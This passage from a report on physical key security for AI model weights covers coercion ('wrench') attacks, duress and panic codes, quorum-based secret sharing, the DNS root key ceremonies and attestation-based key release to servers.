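The best-documented victims of key coercion are cryptocurrency owners, because a thief often needs only a private key to take their money. In January 2026, five men held a couple and their three children at home near Le Mans, France, for 40 minutes to get an access code, according to *Une famille ligotée chez elle pour un code crypto* (Loupia, 2026). People in the field call this a "wrench attack", after a web cartoon in which attackers threaten their victim with a five-dollar wrench instead of breaking the encryption.

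The blockchain security company CertiK counted 72 such attacks in 2025, 75% more than the year before (*2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report*). Its *Intel3D H1 2026 Wrench Attacks* (2026) lists 52 in the first half of 2026, up from 39 a year earlier. Home invasions rose from 1 to 20 and kidnappings from 12 to 16.

Part of this increase may come from better reporting. CertiK includes only attacks that are public and that it can verify, while the French interior minister has given official totals for crypto-related physical incidents, a broader category:

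| Attacks in France | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertiK | 10 | 33 | 230% |
| French authorities | 45 | 77 | 71% |

CertiK's count was 22% of the official figure in 2025 and 43% in 2026. If the authorities' definition stayed the same, the real increase was probably much smaller than the increase in CertiK's count.

Estimates disagree on whether losses from violent crypto thefts are rising or falling. In August, Muncaster (2026) reported in *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* that the analysis firm Chainalysis put thefts at $30 million for 2026 so far. Its totals including failed and blocked attempts were $316 million in 2024, $180 million in 2025 and $107 million for 2026 so far, according to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026). CertiK's total, which also includes ransom demands,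 rose from $10.5 million in the first half of 2025 to $124 million in the first half of 2026. A few large cases can change the trend, since a single British victim lost about $24 million.

Many victims tell nobody. Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Wrench Attacks*, found 105 attacks in news reports and interviewed ten victims and experts. All the victims they interviewed had signed up as experts and mentioned being attacked only during the interview. Victims feared that publicity would bring another attack. Experience in computer security did not protect people, and the attackers ranged from organised gangs to friends and relatives. A separate public list of attacks, kept by Jameson Lopp of the Bitcoin storage firm Casa, roughly tripled between 2023 and 2025, according to the blog DSHR (2026).

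We can't calculate the risk to an individual key holder from these counts, because nobody knows how many people hold cryptocurrency keys worth stealing. An AI key is also harder to turn into cash. The cases do show how attackers choose their victims. CertiK describes gangs that combine leaked customer records with social media to find addresses and relatives, and French authorities allege that a tax office employee sold criminals information about investors. Attackers often threaten a spouse, parent or child instead of the key holder. A developer should keep the names and addresses of its key custodians confidential and include their families in its security planning.

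### Duress codes and missed check-ins

On one family of electronic safe locks, an employee can send a silent alarm by entering the code with the last digit one higher or lower. S&G's *Comptronic 6124 and 6125 Electronic Safe Locks Management Guide, Dual Control* gives the example of a code ending in 2, where ending it in 1 or 3 instead sends the alarm. The feature works with or without a time delay. After fifteen minutes, staff can check at the keypad whether the lock sent an alarm. The owner has to buy a separate signal box and switch the feature on, and anyone with the master code can switch it off.

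This rule is easy to remember under stress, but it is also easy to trigger by mistake. Suppose someone gets one digit of a six-digit code wrong, and every position and wrong value is equally likely. The chance of sending an alarm is

1/6 × 2/9 = 1/27

The real chance is probably higher, because neighbouring keys in a row on a keypad differ by one.

A duress code can call for help, and it could also lengthen the delay before a safe opens. But a robber who knows that the usual wait is 15 minutes will become suspicious if it runs longer. The owner can avoid this by making every wait long enough for the police to arrive, or by varying the ordinary wait at random.

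A system could also respond to duress with a decoy. Inventors have patented cash machines that limit the money available after the user enters a duress code, and networks that connect the user to a different database. Decoys are less promising for AI keys because an attacker can test them. A thief who already has the encrypted weights can try a key on them immediately, and anyone with the developer's public key can check whether a signature is genuine.

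A duress code can also destroy data. Bandie's *pam_panic*, a login program for Linux, accepts a panic password and then erases the key slots needed to unlock the encrypted disk. The attacker will soon notice that the disk no longer opens, and may take revenge on the person who typed the password.

If each custodian has to check in at set times, a missed check-in raises the alarm without any action from the victim. According to CertiK, kidnappers in Malaysia held a South Korean man for four days in April 2026. A daily check-in would have raised the alarm on the first or second day. It would have done little for the family near Le Mans, because a daily check-in has only a 3% chance of falling due within a given 40 minutes. Attackers can also force a victim to check in, so the check-in needs its own duress code.

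Custodians also sometimes forget to check in. If six custodians each miss 1% of their daily check-ins, the owner will get about 22 false alarms a year. A sensible response to a missed check-in is to phone the custodian and suspend their access until someone confirms they are safe.

### When the attacker knows about the panic code

Because an attacker can read a lock's manual, Clark and Hengartner assume in *Panic Passwords* that he knows how the system works and lacks only the codes. They also assume that he can watch what the victim types, make the victim log in several times with different codes, and make them write down every code so that he can pick one at random.

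Whether a panic code works depends on what the attacker wants. In the simplest design, the user has one normal code and one panic code, and both open the door. If the attacker has to avoid an alarm, demanding both codes defeats his purpose, because one of them will send it. If he picks one at random from a written list, he has an even chance of setting off the alarm. Clark and Hengartner think a 50% risk of capture is probably enough to deter most such attackers. Adding panic codes raises the risk, because with m panic codes and one normal code, his chance of picking the normal one is 1/(m + 1).

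The same design fails if the attacker doesn't mind setting off an alarm and needs only one genuine login. Clark and Hengartner imagine a cash machine that gives out marked banknotes when the victim enters a panic code. The robber makes the victim withdraw money with both the normal code and the panic code, so one of the two bundles will be unmarked.

One remedy is to lock the account whenever someone uses two different codes within a set period, and to keep it locked until the robber has had to leave. The order of the codes must not matter. If only the panic code caused a lock, the robber could threaten to hurt the victim if the account locked, and would learn from the result which code he had been given. The design still has a gap if the robber knows that the victim logged in normally a few minutes earlier, because a lock then reveals that the new code is the panic code.

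Locking doesn't help against someone who can keep up the pressure for weeks, such as an abusive partner or an employer. The victim then needs an endless supply of panic codes. Treating every wrong password as a panic code would provide one, but every typing error would send a false signal, and the user would get no error message. Clark and Hengartner propose a password of five dictionary words instead. Any other five dictionary words send a panic signal, and anything else produces an ordinary error. With 25,000 words there are

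25,000<sup>5</sup> ≈ 2<sup>73</sup>

possible passwords. Most typing errors should produce something that isn't a word, although the researchers did not measure how many. They also describe a version in which the user clicks on parts of five pictures.

| Design | Attacker who must avoid an alarm | Attacker who needs one genuine login and must leave soon | Attacker who can keep trying |
|---|---|---|---|
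| One panic code | Succeeds half the time by picking at random | Succeeds by demanding both codes | Succeeds |
| One panic code, with a lock after two different codes | Succeeds half the time | Succeeds half the time | Succeeds by waiting for the lock to end |
| Any other five dictionary words | Victim can keep giving panic codes | Victim can keep giving panic codes | Victim can keep giving panic codes |

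The last design protects the victim only if the system appears to behave normally after the victim enters a panic code. If it returns false data, the attacker can demand two logins and compare the results. If they differ, at least one is false. The system would need an unlimited supply of convincing decoys, and Clark and Hengartner leave that problem unsolved.

A time delay helps hide the use of a panic code, because the normal code produces the same wait. The system doesn't have to reveal its decision until the wait ends, when help may already have arrived. If a request to a key service needs approval from people elsewhere, one of them can refuse it, and the attacker can't tell whether the victim prompted the refusal.

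The attacker may also ignore the codes and force the victim to reveal the information needed to reset them. For serious uses, Clark and Hengartner see no alternative to setting and resetting codes in person, in a place where nobody can coerce the user. They did not test their designs on users, so their work does not show how many frightened people would remember a panic code or dare to use it.

### Secrets that users cannot state

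Bojinov and colleagues (2014), in *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography*, tried to make disclosure impossible by teaching people a password they could use but not describe. The method relied on implicit learning, the kind that lets someone ride a bicycle without being able to explain how.

Participants played a computer game in which circles fell down six columns, and pressed the matching key as each circle reached the bottom. Most of the circles followed a hidden, repeating sequence of 30 keys. Each sequence contained every ordered pair of different keys exactly once, so that players could not learn it by noticing common pairs. The number of such sequences is

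6<sup>4</sup> × 24<sup>6</sup> ≈ 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup>

or about 38 bits. Training involved 3,780 circles and took 30 to 45 minutes. To log in, a user plays for five or six minutes with the trained sequence mixed among two unfamiliar ones, and the system looks for better performance on the trained one.

Right after training, participants pressed the correct key 79.2% of the time on their own sequence and 70.6% on the others. The difference was clear for the group but not for every individual:

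| Time since training | People whose own sequence the test could identify |
|---|---|
| None | 25 of 35 (71%) |
| One week | 15 of 32 (47%) |
| Two weeks, with a test twice as long | 49 of 80 (61%) |

Participants could not easily recognise their sequence. They rated its familiarity at 6.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.15 for sequences they had never seen. An experiment with 34 people checked whether an attacker could reconstruct a sequence by testing a captive on every possible run of three keys. They scored 73.9% on runs from their own sequence and 73.2% on the rest, which is no reliable difference. Longer runs do reveal something, but the attacker would have to test each of the 750 possible runs of four keys several times.

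The system performs poorly as a lock. It would have turned away 29% of users immediately after training. The statistical test also lets someone with no knowledge pass by luck up to one time in 20, so an impostor's chances are far better than a 38-bit secret should allow. A skilled player could do even better by deliberately playing badly on two of the three sequences, with a one-in-three chance of favouring the right one. Bojinov and colleagues propose training each user on four sequences and hiding them among eight others, which would reduce that chance to one in 495.

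The design also needs a guard to check that a real person is playing without electronic help. An attacker who gets several attempts could memorise the sequences, try them on a captive, and then practise the right one. The method prevents only disclosure, so a gang holding a custodian's family could still send the custodian to the facility to log in as usual.

Schneier (2012), in *Implicit Passwords*, liked the direction of the research but called the system unrealistic because people won't spend 45 minutes learning a password and minutes using it. That time would matter less for a root key that custodians use a few times a year. The bigger problem for them is forgetting the password, and the experiments tested retention for only two weeks.

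### False signals and automatic erasure

Coercion is rare, so most duress signals at a busy door will be mistakes. Assume that staff open a vault 20 times a day, that one opening in 10,000 sends an accidental signal, and that real coercion happens once in 50 years. Then

false signals per year = 20 × 365 / 10,000 = 0.73

true signals per year = 1 / 50 = 0.02

There are about 37 false signals for each true one, so the chance that a given signal is genuine is 0.02 / 0.75, or 2.7%. This assumes coerced employees always send the signal. If only half dare to, there are 73 false signals for each true one.

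One false alarm every 16 months is a small price if the response is to send guards. If the response is to erase keys, the owner has to compare costs. Let L be the loss that erasure prevents in a real attack and C the cost of erasing keys needlessly. Automatic erasure is worthwhile only if

0.02 × L > 0.73 × C

For a loss of $100 million, C has to be below about $2.7 million. Erasing one of several replicas may well cost less than that, but the attacker could then target another. Erasing all of them could cost far more.

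The result depends heavily on how often people use the door and how careful they are:

| Openings | Accidental signals | False signals per year | Chance that a signal is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 a day | 1 in 10,000 | 0.73 | 2.7% |
| 20 a day | 1 in 100,000 | 0.073 | 22% |
| 4 a year | 1 in 100 | 0.04 | 33% |
| 4 a year | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0004 | 98% |

A duress signal at a vault that staff open four times a year is much more likely to be real than one at a busy door. But people who enter a code so rarely are also more likely to get it wrong, and if they signal duress by mistake once in 100 entries, two out of three signals are still false.

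The owner could also require two people to enter codes, and have the system erase the keys only if both signal duress. If their mistakes are independent, an accidental double signal at the busy door would occur about once in 14,000 years. However, the system would not erase the keys during an attack if one of the two were too frightened to signal.

### Who may erase the keys deliberately

Some modules also let people trigger erasure by hand. Ultra Electronics AEP (2014) says the level 4 module inside its Keyper Plus, a network appliance for storing keys, has external connections that force a tamper response. These let the maker of the surrounding product add features such as an "emergency erase all" button. Unless that maker adds a further check, anyone who can reach the button can erase the keys without anyone else's approval.

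Logging in to the module, by contrast, requires at least two smart cards from a set of two to nine that the owner issues for each role. One person therefore can't back up a key, but might be able to destroy all of them. Letting one person erase the keys makes some sense, because erasure reveals nothing and a guard facing armed intruders has no time to find a colleague. But an angry employee could also destroy them, as could anyone who forces a member of staff to press the button. The manufacturer knows of no way to recover the keys without the owner's cards.

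Whoever can reach the button should therefore have no access to the backup cards or to the button at another site. An owner can also give staff a way to stop the module without erasing anything. In the Keyper's certified mode, one person can do this by switching off the external power, which logs everyone out. An internal battery preserves the keys, and the module can't go back into service until enough operators have presented their cards (at least two). A false alarm then causes some downtime, but an attacker who takes the module away has one that still contains its keys.

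### Dividing access among several people

Coercing one custodian isn't enough to open a vault or use a key if doing so requires more than one person. CertiK argues that letting one person move all of a company's cryptocurrency is fragile, and recommends several signers in different places, withdrawal delays, and an emergency freeze that doesn't depend on the person under threat. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) also recommends separating key material across people and locations, because a transaction made under coercion is technically valid and irreversible.

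The simplest form of shared control is a two-person rule, under which nobody may enter a room or use a key without a second authorised person. A quorum is more flexible. It sets the minimum number of key holders who must act together, written k of n. With a quorum of 3 of 5, any three key holders are enough, so two can be absent.

With secret sharing, an owner can divide a key so that k shares rebuild it and fewer reveal nothing. Adi Shamir published the usual method in 1979. The owner picks a prime number p larger than the secret S, chooses random numbers a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>k−1</sub>, and forms the polynomial

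f(x) = S + a<sub>1</sub>x + a<sub>2</sub>x<sup>2</sup> + … + a<sub>k−1</sub>x<sup>k−1</sup> mod p

where "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. The first custodian gets f(1), the second f(2), and so on. Any k of these values determine the polynomial, and f(0) is the secret.

For a quorum of 2 of 3, the polynomial is a straight line. Take S = 7, a<sub>1</sub> = 5 and p = 17. The shares are f(1) = 12, f(2) = 0 and f(3) = 5. The first and third custodians can recover the secret by calculating where their line crosses zero:

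S = (3 × 12 − 1 × 5) / (3 − 1) = 31 / 2 = 7 mod 17

(Dividing 31 by 17 leaves a remainder of 14, and half of 14 is 7.) A custodian who knows only that f(1) = 12 learns nothing about the secret, and neither does an attacker who coerces that custodian, because each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one line through that point.

The Keyper uses this kind of polynomial to back up its storage master key, which encrypts the copies of other keys that leave the module. The owner splits the master key among four to nine cards and chooses how many, at least two, are needed to restore it.

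Someone who obtains k shares can rebuild the backup key anywhere, but someone with k login cards and their PINs still has to get past the vault and the guards to reach the module. Shares therefore need storage at least as secure as the module's, and the owner should bring them together only in a protected place.

The module counts cards but can't check that each is held by a different person. If a custodian going on holiday leaves a card and PIN with a colleague, one person can meet a quorum of two. Also, once the operators have put the Keyper online, it carries out requests from the network without requiring further cards, so an attacker who coerces the administrator of an approved server may get what he wants without approaching any custodian.

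### Choosing the quorum

A higher k makes coercion harder but also makes it more likely that too few custodians are available. Suppose an attacker who targets the whole group has a chance q of coercing each custodian, independently of the others. The chance of reaching the quorum is

P(coercion) = Σ C(n, i) × q<sup>i</sup> × (1 − q)<sup>n−i</sup>, for i from k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. If each custodian is unavailable with probability u on a given day, the owner can't use the key when more than n − k are missing:

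P(unavailable) = Σ C(n, i) × u<sup>i</sup> × (1 − u)<sup>n−i</sup>, for i from n − k + 1 to n

The table uses invented values of q = 5% and u = 10%.

| Quorum | Attacker coerces enough people | Too few custodians available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 1 of 3 | 14% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 27% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.3% |
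| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 0.09% |

Adding custodians without raising the number required for access makes coercion easier, because the attacker has more people to choose from. A 2-of-5 quorum is three times as easy to coerce as a 2-of-3 quorum. Requiring every custodian is impractical, since one person's illness stops the work. Raising both numbers together, from 2 of 3 to 3 of 5 and beyond, reduces both the risk of coercion and the risk that absences block access.

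These figures are too optimistic if one attack can catch the custodians together. If the chance of such an attack is 1%, perhaps because they share an office or travel to the same meeting, the risk of coercion is about 1.1% for 3 of 5 and 1.0% for 5 of 9. Moving custodians to different sites then reduces the risk far more than adding four new ones. A two-person rule has the same weakness, because a gang that enters the vault while both people are inside has everyone it needs. At least one approval should come from a person at another site.

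Distant custodians also need grounds for refusing a request. An attacker can force one custodian to phone the others and ask for a routine approval, so custodians who approve any request from a familiar voice add little protection. They could check each request against a schedule agreed in advance and ask for a duress code during the call.

Sharing access protects the custodians themselves only if attackers know that access is shared. A gang that believes one person can open the vault may still kidnap that person, and may not believe a captive who says otherwise. The developer should therefore announce that nobody can act alone, while keeping the custodians' names secret.

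In a k of n scheme, an attacker who detains n − k + 1 custodians, or three in a 3 of 5 scheme, can also stop the owner from using the key. The owner then needs a way to appoint replacements, which an attacker could try to use to install accomplices. The module or the vault should require at least the same quorum to appoint a custodian as to use the key, and impose a delay during which the remaining custodians can object.

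## How do these protections work together at the DNS root key facilities?

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into network addresses. The DNS root key signs a lower-level key, which signs the root zone, the system's top-level directory. These signatures let computers that look up names check that nobody has altered the answers on the way.

The DNS root key signs other keys instead of encrypting them, but its owners face the same physical threats as an AI developer, and they publish their procedures, recordings and failures. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of ICANN, holds the key. ICANN coordinates the internet's names, and PTI performs a set of functions known as IANA, so the documents appear under all three names. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, PTI usually uses the key four times a year, at scheduled ceremonies. It has two facilities,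 in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

### From the street to the key

PTI divides each facility into tiers, and people must pass through the lower tiers to reach the higher ones. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Security Policy* (2025) sets the rules for most of them. Visitors show government photo identification and sign in, and reception staff check bags where possible. A few authorised employees can go as far as tier 3 alone, using a badge and a second form of authentication. They must notify an access manager first. IANA treats any entry the manager hasn't approved as an intrusion, so an impostor with a stolen badge would set off a response by opening a door.

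The doors stay locked if the power fails, and the alarm system has at least 30 minutes of battery power. A lost connection to the monitoring company also counts as an intrusion, so burglars can't silence the alarm by cutting the line. The company contacts guards on the site, who must remove the intruder or call the police. The policy sets no deadline for the guards, so an outsider can't work out whether they would arrive before an intruder broke through the barriers.

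Tier 4 is the ceremony room. Nobody may be there alone, a rule meant to stop a corrupt insider or a visitor from spending even a few minutes unobserved with the equipment. The room must be at least 10 metres from any unmonitored public area, because a module's radio emissions are harder to pick up from a distance.

Entering the safe room, tier 5, requires both a ceremony administrator, who runs the ceremony, and an internal witness, so a technician must be accompanied by both. This partly addresses Anderson's worry about maintenance engineers whose escorts don't understand the work, since one of the escorts here handles the equipment at ceremonies.

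The room contains two safes at tier 6, one for equipment and one for credentials. Each has its own safe security controllers, who can open it but need an escort to reach it. A corrupt administrator can therefore reach the safes but not open them. When IANA chose new modules, the modules had to fit in a GSA Class 5 container, a type rated to resist forced entry for ten man-minutes.

The modules are stored in the equipment safe in signed, sealed and numbered tamper-evident bags. Someone who swapped a module would also need a bag with the right number and signatures. The modules go in the upper compartment in case of a flood.

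The credentials safe holds deposit boxes belonging to seven crypto officers from outside the organisation, and each officer keeps the key to one box. The administrator has a guard key, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) requires both keys to open a box. The credentials that activate the module are inside the box, in another numbered bag. Anyone who robbed an officer at home would get only a metal key to a box in a guarded building.

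At tier 7, three of the seven officers insert their credentials into the module one at a time and enter a PIN. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) calls this a common PIN, so it probably offers little protection against a dishonest officer, and the protection comes from requiring three officers' credentials.

### Seven people from four roles

Using the root key takes at least seven people: an administrator, a witness, a controller for each safe, and three officers. Nobody may hold two roles. Each of the two facilities has its own seven officers, and seven other people hold shares of the key that decrypts the backups. None of these 21 may be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Nobody who controls the root key may take part in controlling Verisign's lower-level key.

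PTI designed these combinations so that, if 5% of trusted people were dishonest, the chance that those people could together use the key would be below one in a million. That is plausible if few people hold each staff role. The chance is about one in three million with two administrators, two witnesses and two controllers per safe, but it rises to nearly two in a million with five administrators and five witnesses, because each role is more likely to include someone dishonest.

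The calculation treats each person's dishonesty as independent, so it doesn't cover a gang that takes a whole ceremony hostage. IANA announces the date and place months ahead, and the ceremony puts everyone needed to use the key in one building. The physical security policy doesn't mention duress codes. The best protection may be the audience. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* invites the public to read the script beforehand and watch a live broadcast, so viewers can notice departures from the script.

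Small departures from the ceremony script are common. In *DNS Root Key Signing*, on the blog of LACNIC, the Latin American internet registry, a crypto officer wrote that the April 2025 ceremony was the first in their two years of service with no exceptions. A viewer therefore can't treat every deviation as a sign of an attack.

### Three months of signatures in one day

The key can spend most of the year in a safe because PTI uses it to make signatures in advance. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that Verisign sends a file of public keys a month or two before each ceremony. The file covers the next calendar quarter, divided into nine slots of ten days, and the module signs the keys for every slot in one session. Verisign then signs the root zone every day with its own key in its own module.

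Advance signing also gives PTI time to recover if it loses the key. PTI would discover the loss by the next ceremony, when Verisign would still have at least 33 days of signatures. PTI allows itself 48 hours to create a replacement and promises at least 30 days' notice before using it. That adds up to 32 days, which leaves one day to spare.

Losing the key would take several failures at once, because both facilities hold copies and PTI uses them equally. If a disaster closes one, PTI aims to restore essential operations within 48 hours. Couriers carry encrypted copies of a new key between the sites only before the key goes into use, so PTI could abandon the key if a copy disappeared on the way.

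To decrypt a backup, PTI needs five of the seven outside share holders, who keep their credentials in sealed bags in different parts of the world. The share holders can't recover the key on their own, because an administrator, a witness and a controller have to fetch the encrypted copies from the equipment safe.

### The safe that would not open

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff doing routine maintenance couldn't open one of the two safes. A locking mechanism wouldn't retract (Schneier, 2020, *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe*). PTI postponed the ceremony, although some participants had already flown in. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) stated that the fault posed no threat to the safe's contents.

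PTI's president, Kim Davies, considered moving the ceremony to the Culpeper facility, which he called a complete replica in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020). However, moving would have meant assembling different crypto officers, because each officer's key opens a box at only one site. PTI decided to repair the safe instead.

Starting on Friday, 14 February, a locksmith spent two full working days lying on the floor and drilling out what The Register (2020) called "a government-grade lock". *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (Davies, 2020), posted on Saturday afternoon, local time, reported that the safe was open and that workers were fitting a new lock. The ceremony went ahead that evening, about three days late.

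The failure shows that a lock can shut out its owner as well as a thief. It did no damage because the ceremony was preparing signatures for a quarter that began seven weeks later, and a second site held the same key. PTI's maintenance check found the fault before the ceremony started, but a check a week earlier would have saved several people a trip. The two days of drilling don't show how long the safe would resist a burglar, who could use rougher methods than a locksmith who has to spare the contents.

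The next ceremony showed that the independence of an outside quorum depends on the arrangements for when its members can't attend. The pandemic prevented outside officers from travelling in April 2020, so four of them sent their deposit-box keys to staff, who acted on their behalf, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*. For that ceremony, employees could reach the quorum of three with no outsider in the room. ICANN's board approved the plan, and the module produced signatures covering nine months instead of three so that staff wouldn't soon have to repeat it.

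### New modules and a new key

PTI kept the key in Keyper modules, the level 4 devices with the emergency-erase connection described in the previous section. In April 2023 it learned that the manufacturer was ending production with no successor. The modules couldn't export the key to another maker's device, so PTI would need a new key to change hardware. It had enough spare units to last for years, but didn't want to rely on them without the manufacturer's support.

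ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) explains why the organization chose the Luna, a small USB module from Thales. Its screen shows people in the room what it is doing, and it can sit in a safe for long periods without external power. Officers' credentials are now identical at the two sites, so a set stolen from one would also work at the other. ICANN accepted this risk because the deposit-box keys still tie each officer to one site.

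PTI's rules had required level 4, but the Luna was a candidate for level 3, so PTI changed the rules. ICANN reasoned that the main benefit of level 4 was a sensor system that works even when the module is switched off, and that the long-life batteries this system needs could become a single point of failure. It added that if intruders got physical access to the modules, its response would be the same at either level.

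That argument is reasonable for a module that spends months in a safe, where a flat battery is probably more likely than a theft by someone equipped to extract the key. But it doesn't account for the time between a theft and the point when computers that check signatures stop trusting the old key. PTI promises an emergency replacement within 48 hours, but those computers may need weeks to adopt it. A thief who extracted the old key in that time could forge signatures that the computers would still accept. A level 4 enclosure would make extraction less likely.

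Replacing the key took three and a half years from the manufacturer's announcement:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | PTI learns that Keyper production is ending |
| 26 April 2024 | PTI creates the new key, KSK-2024, in Luna modules in Culpeper |
| 17 July 2024 | PTI copies it to El Segundo |
| 11 January 2025 | The new key first appears in the root zone |
| 11 October 2026 | The new key replaces the old one for signing |
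| 11 January 2027 | Planned revocation of the old key |
| 29 April 2027 | Planned deletion of the old key |

Most of that time went into getting the new key to DNS resolvers worldwide, the servers that look up names for users. Resolvers trust a new key automatically only after detecting it for 30 days, and some need a manual update. According to ICANN, more than 95% of the resolvers that reported their status had adopted the new key by July 2026. A resolver without it would have stopped working properly after the change.

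The change happened on schedule at 14:00 UTC on 11 October, the second in the key's history. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* confirms that KSK-2024 is now signing the root zone. Four days later, ICANN said that the change had gone to plan and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. Nobody had to open a safe on the day of the change, because the August ceremony had already produced the signatures for that quarter.

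### Which parts suit AI keys

An AI developer could copy most of this for a code-signing key, because firmware releases are infrequent and usually planned, and a signature can be made in a vault and used elsewhere. But under its policy, PTI only has to be able to hold a ceremony well within 30 days. That is far too slow for an urgent fix, so a developer's key holders would have to live closer to the vault or be on call.

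The division of labour with Verisign is also worth copying. One key stays offline and certifies a second key, which Verisign uses every day and replaces each quarter. This limits the damage from a break-in where the second key is kept.

Ceremonies are a poor fit for routine use of a weight-encryption key. PTI can prepare three months of signatures because they are harmless to publish, but a developer can't prepare decryptions in advance because they would expose data keys that must stay secret. Servers also restart at unpredictable times, and seven people can't gather for each restart. The module that unwraps data keys therefore has to stay online, with ceremonies reserved for creating the root key, changing who may use it and restoring backups.

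PTI can also justify a weaker enclosure more easily because it can replace a stolen signing key. Replacing a stolen weight key doesn't recover the model, so a developer has more reason to pay for level 4.

Changing hardware should be easier for weight keys than it was for PTI. A developer can unwrap each data key in the old module and wrap it again in the new one, without millions of other people having to update anything. The change can be harder for code-signing keys than for the DNS root key if a chip maker has built the matching public key permanently into its processors.

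An AI developer would find PTI's openness harder to copy. PTI can broadcast its ceremonies because the signatures are public anyway, but a developer that did so would reveal when its custodians gather and what its vault looks like. It could instead bring in outside key holders and auditors under confidentiality agreements, though they would see less than PTI's audience does and the public would have to trust what they say.

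## How would an AI developer guard the keys to its model weights?

A developer needs its weight keys every time a server loads the model, whereas the DNS root key spends most of the year in a safe. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, 2024 guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, advises organisations to encrypt stored weights and keep the encryption keys in a hardware security module. A developer that does so must still protect each key from creation to destruction.

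### Creating the key

The key has to exist before training starts, because training produces copies of the model long before it ends. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) note in their NIST draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, that training involves frequent checkpointing. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights that lets a training run resume after a failure, and one from late in training may be nearly as valuable as the finished model. If the developer creates the key only when training ends, months of checkpoints will sit unencrypted in storage.

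Each checkpoint can have its own data key, so a thief who gets one data key can open only one checkpoint. Hourly checkpoints over 90 days would need 2,160 keys, totaling about 69 kilobytes. The root key encrypts all of these keys, so creating it requires the most care.

The physical danger at this stage is that someone altered the equipment before it arrived. Once the module has passed the identity check described earlier, it can generate the root key inside a vault, in front of witnesses from different teams. The module should also generate the data keys, because a key generated on an ordinary server is briefly in that server's memory, where altered hardware could record it.

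### Backing it up

PTI could replace a lost signing key, but a developer that loses every copy of a root key can no longer decrypt its stored weights. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Suppose a model would cost $200 million to replace, and apply the invented failure rates used earlier for replicas with a shared cause of loss. With one module, the yearly chance of losing the key is 2.1%, so the expected loss is $4.2 million a year. A second module reduces that to about $280,000. A third reduces it by only about $80,000 more, but adds about $200,000 a year in expected losses from theft, even if a theft does no more harm than the price of training.

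Backups are physically exposed while they travel to a second site, and they remain exposed there if its guards or walls are weaker. A module can encrypt the root key so that only one other module can decrypt it, which makes an intercepted package useless without the receiving module.

A server running the model still holds the weights after the key is lost, and could in principle save them again under a new key. But the server would need software that can export weights, and a thief could use that software to steal them.

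### Releasing the key to a server

In a large AI data centre, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson. The system therefore has to release keys to restarted servers automatically, and it relies on attestation to do so.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* divides the work between two parties. The model owner builds and signs the software that will run the model, encrypts the weights, and loads the keys and release rules into an on-premises key management system. The data centre operator configures the machines and starts the software in a virtual machine inside a TEE. The workload gets the key only after proving that it is the approved software on approved hardware. If a customer owns the premises, its staff work in the same building as the keys, so the key system needs a module and a locked room that they can't enter alone.

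In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in TEEs, released an open format for such rules called Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the format, which is for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the software versions approved to load them. Each version has a "measurement", a cryptographic identifier that changes if the software does. The model's builder and the key's custodian both sign the manifest.

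A release then works like this, with D as the data key:

1. The server asks the custodian's key broker for D. The broker replies with a random challenge c that works only once.
2. The server creates a temporary pair of keys and keeps the private one. Its processor signs a report containing the challenge c, the measurement m of the running software, and the temporary public key P.
3. The broker checks that the signature comes from a genuine processor whose certificate nobody has revoked, that c is the challenge it just sent, and that m is on the approved list. If the manifest requires it, the broker also checks a report from the AI accelerator.
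4. The broker encrypts D with P and sends back E<sub>P</sub>(D). If any check fails, it sends nothing.

The challenge stops an attacker from reusing an old report. Including P stops an attacker from passing off another server's report as their own, because only the server with the matching private key can decrypt the reply. The Agentic AI Foundation article *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, adds that the broker has to know in advance which manifest to trust. Otherwise an attacker could write a manifest that approves a malicious program, sign it with their own keys and submit it.

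If the broker runs on an ordinary server, D passes through that server's memory in step 4, and anyone who tampers with the server may be able to read D. It would be safer for the module to carry out step 4 internally, so that D never leaves the module unencrypted.

WCM also limits how long a server may keep the key. The server has to renew its permission at set intervals, and if it misses a renewal it must stop serving the model and wipe the key. Short intervals leave less time to a thief who disconnects a server and carries it off, but they make the service depend more on the broker. Suppose servers renew every T hours, at the last moment and at evenly spread times. If the broker fails for s hours, where s is less than T, the fraction of servers that have to stop is

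s / T

A 15-minute failure would stop a quarter of the servers if they renew hourly, but only 1% if they renew daily. Servers that start trying to renew halfway through each interval would keep running through any failure shorter than half the interval, so the developer can use hourly renewal without much disruption.

### What attestation leaves open

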